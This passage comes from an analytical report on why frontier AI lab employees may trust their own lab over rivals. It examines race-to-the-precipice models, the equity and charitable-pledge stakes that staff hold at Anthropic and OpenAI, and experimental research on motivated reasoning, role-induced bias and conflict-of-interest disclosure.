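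Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead describes a "race to the top", in which a successful lab's good practices spread because its rivals compete for the same staff and customers. In the model, this would lower b, which could reduce the total risk even without a trust gap. He says that it works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which increases e. Success would also weaken the other argument for speed, because if rivals copied everything that made Anthropic safer, it would matter much less who came first.

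### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

So far, a and b have been fixed numbers, which assumes that a lab's carefulness doesn't change. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats carefulness as a choice that depends on the competition. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

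The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − h, where h is its enmity towards the other teams. If h = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if h = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n equal teams trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × h to it. Against that, there is a 1/n chance that it would win anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at:

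s = μ/(nh), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is halved, both teams choose complete safety and the chance falls to zero. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

In this model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Out of self-interest, it uses its lead to be safer, choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, h. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2 under full enmity, and 0.4 if enmity is halved.

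Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to cut corners. Knowing every team's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but the last row shows that it is less dangerous when cutting corners greatly helps a team win and enmity is fairly low.

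A team with high enmity would hate to lose even to a perfectly safe rival, while a lab employee with a trust gap fears that the rival will be unsafe. Distrust would still affect the equations in the same way as enmity, because a team that expects a rival's AI to have some hidden extra chance of failing will also value the rival's victory less. Believing that the risk is 15% from your own lab and 35% from the rival is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.24. If two equally careful teams both hold this unfounded belief about each other, with μ = 2, their distrust alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to 13% when each knows only its own capability, or 11% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

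*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper compares two outcomes, racing and "pacing". Under pacing, a leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

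In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so racing ahead is more tempting. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Real labs do respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion is more relevant to a deal to slow down. The firms in their model also hold back purely out of self-interest, without trusting each other. An employee who says a rival would never slow down is therefore making a claim about how dangerous the rival thinks AI is, as well as about its character.

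### What the models leave out

Both the two-lab model and Armstrong's assume the race has a single winner whose AI decides everything. If the second or third lab to build advanced AI could also cause a catastrophe, coming first would protect the world only if the winner could stop the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the related worry that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, since even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe.

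With more than two labs, it also matters whose chance of winning you reduce. Suppose going faster raises your lab's chance of winning by 10 points, but 8 of those points come from a competitor as careful as you and only 2 from a reckless one whose risk is 20 points higher than yours. That shift lowers the overall risk by 0.4 points, which is less than the 1 point that haste adds. Staff who justify speed by pointing to the most reckless developer may mostly be reducing the chances of a lab about as careful as their own.

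Neither model includes the benefits of getting AI sooner, the harm from concentrating power in the winner's hands, or an enforceable agreement between the labs, though Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the race.

The models also take a person's estimates as given. An employee's figure for a is an opinion about their own colleagues, and people who already thought well of a lab are more likely to work there. In the two-lab example, if someone believes the gap is 20 points, overestimating it by a little more than 10 points is enough for their hard work to make the world less safe.

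## What do staff stand to gain if their lab succeeds?

Frontier labs pay staff partly in equity, so those who overestimate how safe their lab is may make a lot of money from the mistake. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and many of its staff now hold equity worth many years' salary.

### How lab pay works

Lab equity mostly comes in two forms. A share option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it, so it is worth the difference between that price and the share's current price. A restricted share costs the employee nothing and is worth its full price. Under a typical American vesting schedule, a quarter of either kind of grant becomes the employee's after a year, and the rest follows in instalments over the next three years. Anyone who leaves early loses whatever has not vested.

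Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so OpenAI has arranged occasional sales to investors. In October 2025 its current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion. Some of that increase was the money raised in the round, but people who sold in October still missed a large gain.

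OpenAI plans to list its shares on a stock exchange in 2027 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But listing doesn't let staff sell everything at once. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings (Fore 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*). Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). So even if an employee sells as soon as allowed, the value of more than half of their stake could depend on the share price until spring 2027.

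Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta hold shares in large companies that make most of their money from advertising, so their wealth depends much less on the success of one AI lab. If equity were the main reason staff trust their own lab more than rivals, we would expect that gap in trust to be smaller at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the equity is worth

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its listing (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 19 November, and had fallen about 10% to $87.64 by 23 November.

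*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) values Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the first close after its IPO and closer to $1 trillion since. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion for the same close. The largest figure probably includes shares that staff have rights to but do not yet own, while the other two leave them out. Nolan's figures therefore don't show that Anthropic lost 40% of its value within days.

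Cameron reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Each option was worth about $80 at the listing price. Fore puts the total for all staff at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

Most of them have much less than that. Cameron cites an estimate by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. Those 600 alone would own at least $60 billion. If the estimate is about right, an employee in the middle of the range has roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

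The figures for OpenAI are older and cover only the best-paid people. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by June 2025 some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. To stop people leaving for a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more.

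### What a slowdown would cost an employee

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds 120,000 shares, worth about $10 million at the listing price. If the company stopped training more capable models for a year, customers moved to its rivals, and the share price halved to $41.50, the employee would lose about $5 million. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. At those salaries, the loss equals 12 to 16 years' base pay.

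If the share price fell to $41.50, options to buy at $2.91 would lose 52% of their value. A recent recruit's options to buy at $60, if there are any, would lose all of it, because nobody would pay $60 for a share that sells for $41.50. Newer staff can therefore lose a larger proportion of their options' value, although they usually have fewer dollars at stake.

The halving is an assumption, but a large fall is easy to imagine. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor quoted by Cameron, said Anthropic has to grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Anthropic argues in its filing for the listing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, much of which it would presumably still owe if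 it paused.

A slowdown would cost our employee $5 million, but arguing for one has a much lower expected cost because most employees have little influence over their lab's pace. If speaking up raises the chance of a slowdown by 1 percentage point, the expected cost to our employee is $50,000, or less than two months' pay. Anthropic's seven founders have far more influence and stakes of about $19.9 billion each. If one of them could raise the chance by 10 points, the expected cost to that founder would be about $1 billion, or $200 million if they kept only a fifth of their shares and didn't care what happened to the rest.

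The conflict of interest is worst for the people who decide how fast the lab moves. It explains less about what junior staff think, because their opinions barely affect the share price. But a junior employee may still find it unpleasant to believe that their new house was paid for by something that could kill people, even if they have no influence.

Staff who hold equity also gain more from some changes of pace than from others. Anthropic's shares should fall if it alone slows down and rise if only its rivals do. The effect of a general slowdown is harder to predict, because it would delay the growth investors are paying for but might also protect the leading labs from newcomers. Staff therefore gain most financially if their own lab moves fast and its rivals slow down, which is the puzzling preference this report examines. They would gain just as much from this even if they thought all the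 labs were equally dangerous.

Staff who fear AI also have a selfish reason to be careful, because their shares are no use to them if AI kills them. Staying alive could easily matter more to them than another few million dollars, particularly once they have enough to live on. But everyone on Earth faces the danger and relatively few people own shares, so a risk that looks acceptable to someone with $10 million to gain may look much worse to most other people, who don't stand to make any money from it.

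### Signs that people at the labs think about the money

In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Elon Musk over control of a possible for-profit version of OpenAI, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The diary became evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of betraying its charitable mission.

He was evidently thinking about his own wealth while helping to decide what kind of organisation OpenAI should become, but that doesn't mean wealth decided the matter. People write all sorts of things in diaries, and Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for the most damaging lines. The entry is about one founder's hopes for himself, so it reveals little about how he compared OpenAI's safety with anyone else's.

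Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about how money affects their staff. Fore describes reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate, posting anonymously, recalled answering honestly that they would not be happy. Most people would feel the same, and a lab might be wise to hire someone who admits it. The question is probably a weak filter, because some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and a coach can presumably tell them what Anthropic hopes to hear.

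### Stakes other than money

Even an employee with no shares would have reasons to want their lab to succeed. People who have worked on a leading model can expect good job offers, and their reputation depends partly on whether the lab is still ahead of its rivals.

Access to computing matters too. A university cannot offer anything close to the computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy, so researchers who want to work with the largest models have few places to go. Safety researchers also need the most advanced systems for their most useful experiments, and they can influence how a frontier lab behaves only while their employer remains at the frontier. Even a completely unselfish person could therefore want their lab to stay ahead and be tempted to overlook its faults.

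Some people also want to be present at what they expect to be one of the most important events in history. An employee who quits a year before superintelligence arrives would have to watch from outside. Even changing labs can mean missing months of progress in a fast-moving field. Nolan reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was enforcing agreements that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full salary but with no work to do.

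These rewards depend less than equity does on how fast the whole field moves. Status depends largely on rank, so a slowdown that applied equally to every lab would leave it intact. It would also delay the historic event without excluding anyone who hoped to be there. Someone who cares mainly about status should therefore fear falling behind more than a general slowdown, while someone with a lot of equity might fear both. The conflict of interest is also harder to remove, because people can't sell status or give it to charity.

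### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

Carlsmith raised his own conflict of interest when he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. He wanted to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he recognised that the money might still distort his incentives. Commenters argued over whether he should take any equity.

One critic thought refusing equity in the company was among the most basic precautions for a job like his. Someone who helps decide Claude's character may have to conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe, and they should not stand to lose a fortune if they do. Ideally, such people would also sell their other AI investments. The critic accepted that this would be difficult because AI companies make up so much of the stock market, and thought it less urgent because staff have much more influence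 over their own company's value than over any other's.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said equity might bias a person's judgement about what is safe, and even if it didn't, it might give them a reason to do something bad for the world. He thought leaders had the worst conflict because they hold the most equity and have the most influence.

He decided to accept the equity anyway, at least for now, because it was too much money to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also valued the freedom and security it would bring, including the chance to fund his own projects and help his family. He planned to talk to colleagues, learn more about the job and perhaps give up the shares later. He noted that until the shares vested, he would still have a conflict of interest, because he stood to receive them by staying.

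Another Anthropic employee was much less worried. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about their shares while doing so. They said that if money drove their behaviour, they would put far more effort into reducing their taxes. They did not claim to be unbiased, but thought that their friends and colleagues, their "stable high-status job" and the pleasure of being in the know influenced them much more than money did. They added that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered at least ten times as much as owning equity.

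A commenter replied that people "aren't aware of every factor that influences your decision making". The employee conceded this but was still confident that equity was a tiny part of their bias, and said readers were entitled not to believe them.

The commenter was right that introspection can't settle this. Experiments on conflicts of interest are better evidence than anyone's memory of what they were thinking in a meeting. But introspection is equally poor evidence for the employee's other claim, that social pressure matters more. The employee may well be right, and that would be important because people with no shares could then be nearly as biased. It still wouldn't be a good reason to keep the equity. As another participant said, a person could refuse the equity and also plan how to deal with their friends' influence.

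The commenters also disagreed about whom an equity holder would persuade. An employee whose call for caution would lower the value of their own shares might be more convincing to colleagues, because they would all lose money. But outsiders may find an employee with no shares easier to believe, since many already suspect that labs talk about extinction because it is good for business.

### Cash pay and divestment

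The simplest remedy would be to pay staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith suggested that every frontier lab could stop giving equity to anyone, or that labs could pay only their safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay similar to everyone else's. A third option, if labs did neither, would be to expect safety staff to refuse equity voluntarily, but they would then earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable. Carlsmith worried that paying safety staff less would push talented researchers who care about both safety and money towards capabilities work.

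Matching total pay avoids that problem, and Anthropic could probably afford it. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Paying each of its 5,300 employees an extra $1 million a year in cash would cost $5.3 billion a year, and much less if only safety staff received it. The cash would be a poor substitute for shares that had risen as quickly as Anthropic's, so some people would still prefer a rival that offered equity.

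Paying staff in cash instead of equity would be a large improvement for anyone who judges whether a model is safe, because they would keep what they had already earned if the share price halved. But a well-paid employee would still risk their salary by annoying their boss, as Carlsmith noted, and a lab that runs out of money cannot keep paying high salaries.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested trustees" can generally elect and remove most of the board. The trust is meant to keep the company from putting profit ahead of its responsibilities to the public. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, which would give the final say to the people with the most to gain from a high share price.

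Staff who already own shares could sell them as soon as the rules allow and put the money into investments that don't depend on AI. These sales would also let researchers test the financial explanation of the trust gap. They could ask staff how risky they think each lab is before the selling restrictions end in 2027 and again a year later, then compare those who sold with those who kept their shares. People who are losing faith in Anthropic may be more likely to sell, which could bias the comparison. But if those who sold did not change their minds about the labs at all, it would be harder to argue that equity had been shaping their views.

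Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that, according to a spokesperson, the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The transfer addresses personal gain, but a nonprofit that keeps the shares still has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

### Why pledging shares to charity leaves a conflict

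Anthropic encourages its staff to give away shares by matching what they pledge. An employee commenting on Carlsmith's post said the company adds three shares for each one pledged by relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one for each pledged by later staff, on up to a quarter. About half of Anthropic's staff take part, according to Canelakes.

Suppose our employee with 120,000 shares is entitled to the larger match and pledges half. Ignoring taxes, a halving of the share price would have these effects:

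| | At $83 | At $41.50 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee keeps | $5.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Shares the employee pledges | $5.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Shares Anthropic adds | $14.9 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Total | $24.9 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |

Before the pledge, a halving of the share price would have cost the employee $5 million. Now it would cost them $2.5 million and their chosen charities $10 million. If they value a dollar for those charities at more than 25 cents for themselves, the pledge has given them a stronger reason to want a high share price. With the one-for-one match, the threshold is 50 cents.

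People who take jobs at Anthropic to do good might easily pass that test. They may also find this motive harder to distrust than greed. Someone who would be ashamed to take risks with AI to buy a yacht might feel better about taking them to pay for malaria nets.

The employee who was unworried about equity had made a binding pledge to donate half their shares, and admitted that having donations depend on Anthropic's success was still a source of bias. But they thought their own pledge added little to that bias, because colleagues planned to give much larger sums to similar causes. They estimated that without the pledge, they would still have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

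If so, refusing equity would not fully remove the conflict either. Canelakes estimates that staff pledges, Anthropic's matching shares and a charitable fund set up by the company were together worth about $144 billion at $87.64 a share. Halving the share price would cut that by $72 billion. Anyone who hopes the money will go to causes they care about, including people at nonprofits who have never worked for a lab, has a reason to fear a fall in the price.

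Those figures leave out the founders, who have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity. That share would be worth $112 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could still change their minds and might keep more of any rise in the share price than the pledges would leave them.

A pledge reduces the conflict more if the charity can sell the shares quickly, because the amount it has to spend then no longer depends on how well Anthropic does. But Pollard notes that many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, they and the charities they support will benefit from anything that raises the share price.

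## Do stakes like these change what honest people believe?

Honest people do come to believe what suits their side, sometimes in under an hour. In most experiments on this, having a side was enough to change what people believed. One experiment varied how much people stood to gain and found no clear effect on their private beliefs. Nobody in it had millions of dollars at stake, so equity could still bias lab staff. But giving up their equity might not make them neutral, because they would still have a side.

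### How people come to believe what they want to

The standard account comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without realising that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. They feel objective because they do have reasons. But if they can't build a decent case, they give up, so people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

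In one set of experiments she describes, researchers led some students to think that extraversion was an advantage and others that introversion was. Students who thought introversion was an advantage recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. Students' opinions of themselves shifted too, but not very far. Extraverts still considered themselves much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to think was an advantage.

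People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a vague trait such as sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves, than on one with a clear meaning. The tendency weakens when researchers supply a specific definition. "Responsible" is at least as vague when applied to an AI lab. Staff at one lab might judge it by how much safety research a company publishes, and staff at another by how long a company tests its models before releasing them, so both could sincerely rank their own employer first.

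Kunda's account would explain why staff can be terrified of AI and still trust their own lab. They have watched models misbehave, so they find it hard to justify believing that AI is safe. They can much more easily justify believing that their own lab would handle superintelligence better than its rivals, because no lab has yet had to do it. But staff would also hold both views if AI were dangerous and their lab really were the most careful, so holding them isn't proof of bias.

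People also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people tell someone else that a boring task was very enjoyable. They later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about −0.45 for people who hadn't praised it. According to Kunda, this mostly happens when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because they don't want to think of themselves as bad or foolish. An employee who has chosen to help build something that might kill everyone has an obvious reason to believe that their lab is the careful one, even if they own no shares.

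Thinking hard does not reliably prevent bias. In another experiment in Kunda's review, people read an article about a study of caffeine and disease. Those who had reason to dislike its conclusion, such as heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine was harmful, rated the study's methods lower than other readers did. Yet they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so they had evidently read it carefully. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* adds that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Lab researchers may be very good at evaluating evidence and still be biased about this question.

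Accountability helps more, but the timing matters. People who expect to justify a judgement to others consider more alternatives and make fewer of several common errors. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. If the same is true at labs, telling staff in advance that outsiders will question their safety judgements should do more good than asking them to defend those judgements afterwards.

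### Two sides reading the same case file

The cleanest evidence that having a stake changes beliefs comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver.

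Autor (2006) explains the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, an MIT lecture. Before they negotiated, both people guessed how much a judge had awarded in the case, and each earned an extra dollar for guessing within $5,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. The driver started with $10 and paid the motorcyclist $1 for every $10,000 they agreed on. Delay cost both sides legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

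Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Both groups had the same facts and the same reasons to bargain hard, so the most likely explanation is that people read the file differently once they knew which side they were on.

Lab staff are mostly like people who knew their roles first, because they learn most of what they know about their lab's safety work after joining. Someone who compared the labs carefully before applying to any of them would have a better starting point, but would still interpret everything they learned later from an employee's point of view.

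Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. One statistical analysis of the new and old data combined even favoured no effect. They still called the replication a success, partly because people's tendency to give more weight to arguments for their own side could explain the difference in settlement. The effect is probably real, but the original figures are likely to exaggerate it.

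Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 MBA students, all of whom knew their roles before reading it, and asked about half of the pairs to list those weaknesses before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
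| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 was small enough to be due to chance. The instructions also warned students that people often expect too much from the judge, which may have led some to change their guesses. But in earlier work, two of the researchers had found that telling people about the bias made no difference. Those people expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

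In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) also found that a general appeal to be neutral had no detectable effect. He randomly assigned 391 law students to sides in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most had known their side for 40 minutes or less. In two of the six semesters, he tested the appeal by reminding a random half of the students that they should now answer as neutral observers.

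Spamann's students had no financial stake in the case and no reason to care who won once the exercise was over. Lab staff spend years working for their side, although unlike the students, they chose it.

### What this could do to a slowdown agreement

Biased expectations also make agreements harder to reach. In the 1997 experiment, the two sides' guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. Lab staff who overestimate their own lab's safety might similarly reject slowdown terms that a neutral person would accept.

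People's sense of fairness shifts in the same way. Babcock and colleagues describe an older study in which people heard that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Those who imagined they had worked the ten hours thought they deserved $35.24, while those who imagined someone else had done so thought $30.29 was fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a similar bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

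In a deal to slow AI, staff at the leading lab and staff at a lab that is behind could want different terms, each believing they were just asking for equal treatment. The labs would find it easier to agree if they settled the terms before they knew which of them would be ahead when the deal took effect, but in practice they already have a fairly good idea.

### Auditors and advisers who meant to be impartial

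Auditors have a conflict of interest much like that of a lab's safety staff, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American firms. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them. The others imagined working for an investor who was thinking of buying into it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

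Eight percentage points is a modest difference, and the cases were hypothetical. But the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and his co-authors then tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion on its value, then privately told the experimenters what they really thought it was worth. An adviser earned $3 if this private figure was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on.

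Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Since they had a reason to be accurate and nobody to impress, they probably believed what they wrote. They knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

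The experimenters also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat fee, some a payment that rose with their client's success, and some could earn up to $10 more if the client chose to reward them. Pay made no significant difference to the advisers' private valuations, but it did affect what they told their clients. Only 17% of advisers who hoped for a reward endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes they suggested were in the client's favour.

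In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a flat fee. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' advisers still gave higher private figures than buyers' advisers ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), and how well they knew the client made no significant difference.

This partly supports the Anthropic employee who thought that equity was a minor source of their bias. Each experiment had 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and condition, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of money. The sums were also tiny. An adviser paid by results gained 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in the client's favour, whereas an employee's shares in their lab can be worth $10 million, more than any experimenter could afford to pay.

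Moore and colleagues suggest that money may sometimes even protect people's beliefs from bias. Someone who argues for a client for the fee can explain their behaviour to themselves without deciding that the client was right. Someone who does it out of loyalty doesn't have that explanation, so they are more likely to come to believe the client was right. If that applies at labs, an engineer who joined mainly for the pay may see their employer more clearly than one who joined out of idealism. The experiments weren't designed to test this idea.

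### Bankers who bought houses

Large stakes are easier to study outside the laboratory. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong looked at the home purchases of 400 people who had worked with mortgage-backed securities, the investments that collapsed when American house prices fell. If these people had known a crash was coming, they could have sold their homes or at least put off buying, but they did neither. Many bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones near the top of the market, and they did no better than the lawyers and stock analysts the researchers compared them with.

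The mortgage staff bet their own money on the same belief about housing that their employers were profiting from. This is good evidence that they believed what they told customers. It is weaker evidence that their pay caused the belief, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have gone to work in mortgages, and high earners buy expensive houses anyway.

The bankers who misjudged the housing market are probably the closest parallel to lab staff, who would also suffer if they were wrong. The bankers made this mistake even though they stood to lose a lot of money by it. So we can't assume that lab staff have judged the danger correctly just because their own lives depend on it.

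### Why people see bias in others first

People notice this kind of bias much more readily in others than in themselves. In a survey published in 2001, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee asked 105 trainee doctors at an American hospital programme about gifts and other promotions from drug companies. Of these doctors, 61% said the promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Any one of them might have been right about themselves, but as a group they were either too confident in themselves or too cynical about their colleagues. The survey didn't measure what they prescribed, so we can't know which from its results.

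The psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In their surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Most of the participants who then read a description of the tendency to rate oneself too highly still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

Emily Pronin later developed the explanation with Gilovich and Ross in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004). People look inward to judge their own bias and find only their reasons, but they judge other people's bias by behaviour and circumstances. They may also assume that anyone who disagrees with them about something they find obvious must have a motive. Conflicts of interest can also compromise professionals slowly, without their noticing, which Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call "moral seduction" in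 *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006).

The blind spot could lead staff at two equally careful labs to trust their own lab more than the other. They would see that the other lab's staff have large shareholdings and therefore strong reasons to cut corners, but would see only honest arguments about safety behind their own views.

Critics of the labs have the same problem. Some have spent years arguing that the labs are reckless, and their reputations would suffer if they turned out to be wrong. They are also unlikely to notice their bias through introspection.

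### Why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

If people can't see their own bias, perhaps they should declare their interests and let others correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had a closer look. Participants earned more if their guess was accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, but others earned more if it was high.

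Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those who knew the guesser would hear about the conflict suggested about $24. Guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough. They guessed about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden, and earned less money as a result.

The advisers had two likely reasons to exaggerate more. They may have expected the guessers to discount what they said and raised their figures to compensate. They may also have felt entitled to push their own interests because they had given fair warning. Management And Accounting Web, summarising a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reports the same worry about auditors and also reports that investors don't know how much to adjust for a conflict once they hear of it.

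When Carlsmith announced that he would probably accept equity in Anthropic, he told his readers about the conflict of interest. The experiment gives no reason to think that disclosing it made him exaggerate, because its advisers were strangers who gained directly from misleading someone they would never meet again, whereas Carlsmith has a reputation to protect. But his readers face the same difficulty as the guessers. They know that he has a stake in the company, but not whether his estimate of its safety is off by 1 percentage point or 20.

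Disclosure is still better than secrecy for readers who wouldn't otherwise know about the conflict. But publishing staff holdings doesn't make the staff's judgement more reliable, so it can't replace a second opinion from someone without the stake.

### The case against the bias explanation

Psychologists have disputed the evidence for motivated reasoning since at least the 1970s, when critics pointed out that people's existing beliefs could explain most of it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand updated this objection in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). A typical study shows the same evidence to people on opposite political sides and finds that they judge it differently. But the two sides started with different beliefs, and even an unbiased person should judge new evidence partly by how well it fits what they already know.

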